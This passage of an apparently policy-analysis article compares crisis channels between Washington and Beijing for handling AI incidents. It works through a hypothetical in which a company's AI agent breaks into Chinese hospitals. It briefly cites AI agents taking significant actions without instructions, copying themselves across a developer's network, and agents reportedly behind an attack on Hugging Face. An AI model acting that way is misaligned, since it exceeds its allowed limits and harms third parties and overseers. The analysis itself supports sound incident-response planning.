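The technicians also can't settle whether this was an attack, which is what Beijing most wants to know. Under the rules, technical contacts and diplomats each talk to their own counterparts. The diplomats therefore have to start a second conversation, and they may not have seen the evidence from the first.

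**The defence telephone link.** A request at hour 3 leads to a call at noon on Monday in Beijing, if the other side agrees to take it. The request could do harm, since it suggests that China suspects the American armed forces. An American general who says "it wasn't us" may be telling the truth but know nothing about a company's test. The call would not restore the hospitals, but it could be worth making if Chinese commanders were considering retaliation, because the American military could tell them that it had no operation under way. The memorandum now in preparation might shorten the notice, though this is also a guess.

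**The AI channel.** Nearly everything here is an assumption, because in mid-November it still wasn't clear from public statements who would staff the channel. If it has duty officers at all hours and works as Karson and Koh propose, it has one clear advantage, because the American officers can ask every large developer to check its agents at once, without waiting for the server firm.

But someone in Beijing first has to think of using an AI channel. At hour 3 the break-in looks ordinary to hospital staff, who have no evidence that an AI agent is behind it. The company's staff are best placed to recognise an AI incident, but they don't know that the hospitals have been breached. Such a channel may therefore work better for warnings from the country where the agent came from than for questions from the country it reached.

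The example also assumes that the company cooperates. In October the White House called on AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, according to the law firm's bulletin, but the call does not legally oblige them to do so. Even a willing company may not know that its model is involved. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to find that its own agents were probably responsible. At that pace, the company in the example would find its agent at hour 216, and the 48-hour notice would no longer be the slowest step.

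The channel's own rules could also stall it. Karson and Koh would send clearly hostile acts by a state elsewhere, and officials in Beijing may disagree for hours about whether this attack is one. Even after Washington tells Beijing about the company's agent at hour 13, Beijing has to decide whether to believe it, since a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. Technical records would help, if the company agreed to hand them over.

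### Hybrids and what they cost

China would do best to try all three routes, as it does in the example. The two governments would then hold three conversations about one event, and an American diplomat could deny something that an American technician had just confirmed. Under a hybrid arrangement, the governments would have to decide in advance who speaks for each of them and when a case moves from one forum to another.

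One version is a separate AI dialogue with fixed rules for referring cases to other forums. The AI channel would accept any serious incident of unknown origin. Its officers would copy the cyber contacts on anything that involved a break-in, and bring in the defence channel if there were signs of military involvement. Some cases could be missed, because an officer who has referred a case may assume that somebody else is dealing with it. A referral to a military channel that China has stopped answering would also get no response. The AI officers should therefore keep a case open until the other forum confirms that it has taken over.

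Governments could instead add AI to every existing forum and lend them all the same technical experts. They wouldn't need a new institution, and each subject would stay with people who already have a mandate for it. But the forums would duplicate each other's work, which states were already warning against at the Global Mechanism's July session. In October, UNIDIR announced another forum, on AI in international peace and security, where it plans to write guidelines for industry and discuss misuse by armed groups. Small delegations would find it even harder to cover every forum, and the experts would spend a lot of time explaining the same model to different groups.

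A third possibility is a shared front desk, a single office in each government that would receive every alert, whether or not anyone knew that AI was involved, and pass it to the right people. In October 2026 the EU's member governments backed something similar at home, a national entry point for the cybersecurity and data incident reports that several EU laws require. In the hospital example, this would remove the need to guess at hour 3. But the desk would need authority from ministries that guard their own contacts, and Asia Society finds that neither Washington nor Beijing has one body that combines model testing with security authority and diplomacy. Relying on a single desk is also risky, because if China ignored it to show anger, it would cut off the cyber and AI warnings along with the military ones.

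The United States and China have drifted into a loose hybrid. Their economic officials lead the AI dialogue, their defence departments have the new crisis group, and the UN directory is open to their cyber agencies. They most obviously need a referral rule, which would take very little effort to add.

All the hybrids have trouble with definitions, because a case can pass from one forum to the other only if both recognise it. The UN directory is for an "urgent or significant ICT incident". Karson and Koh's channel would cover events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. The American practices of October cover agents that take significant actions without instructions. An agent that copied itself around its developer's own network would meet the third definition but probably not the first two. An agent that attacked a hospital on a criminal's instructions would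 meet the first definition and perhaps the second, but not the third.

Some states wanted the UN working group to write a shared glossary of cyber terms, but others objected that it would take too long and fail. According to WAM's *UN to launch forum on AI in international peace and security* (2026), UNIDIR's new forum is to develop an "AI security lexicon" because people use words such as "autonomy" and "safety" very differently. Karson and Koh suggest that the two governments start from existing ways of classifying AI incidents, including one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

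Instead of a complete dictionary, duty officers could work from a list of examples that both sides would report, and send a message whenever they were unsure. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Routine messages about minor cases would show where the two sides read the list differently. Exercises could also reveal these differences. The UN held the first simulation for its contact directory in March 2025. The hospital case would make a reasonable script for another, provided that the AI and defence duty officers took part and nobody told them at the start what had caused the failure.
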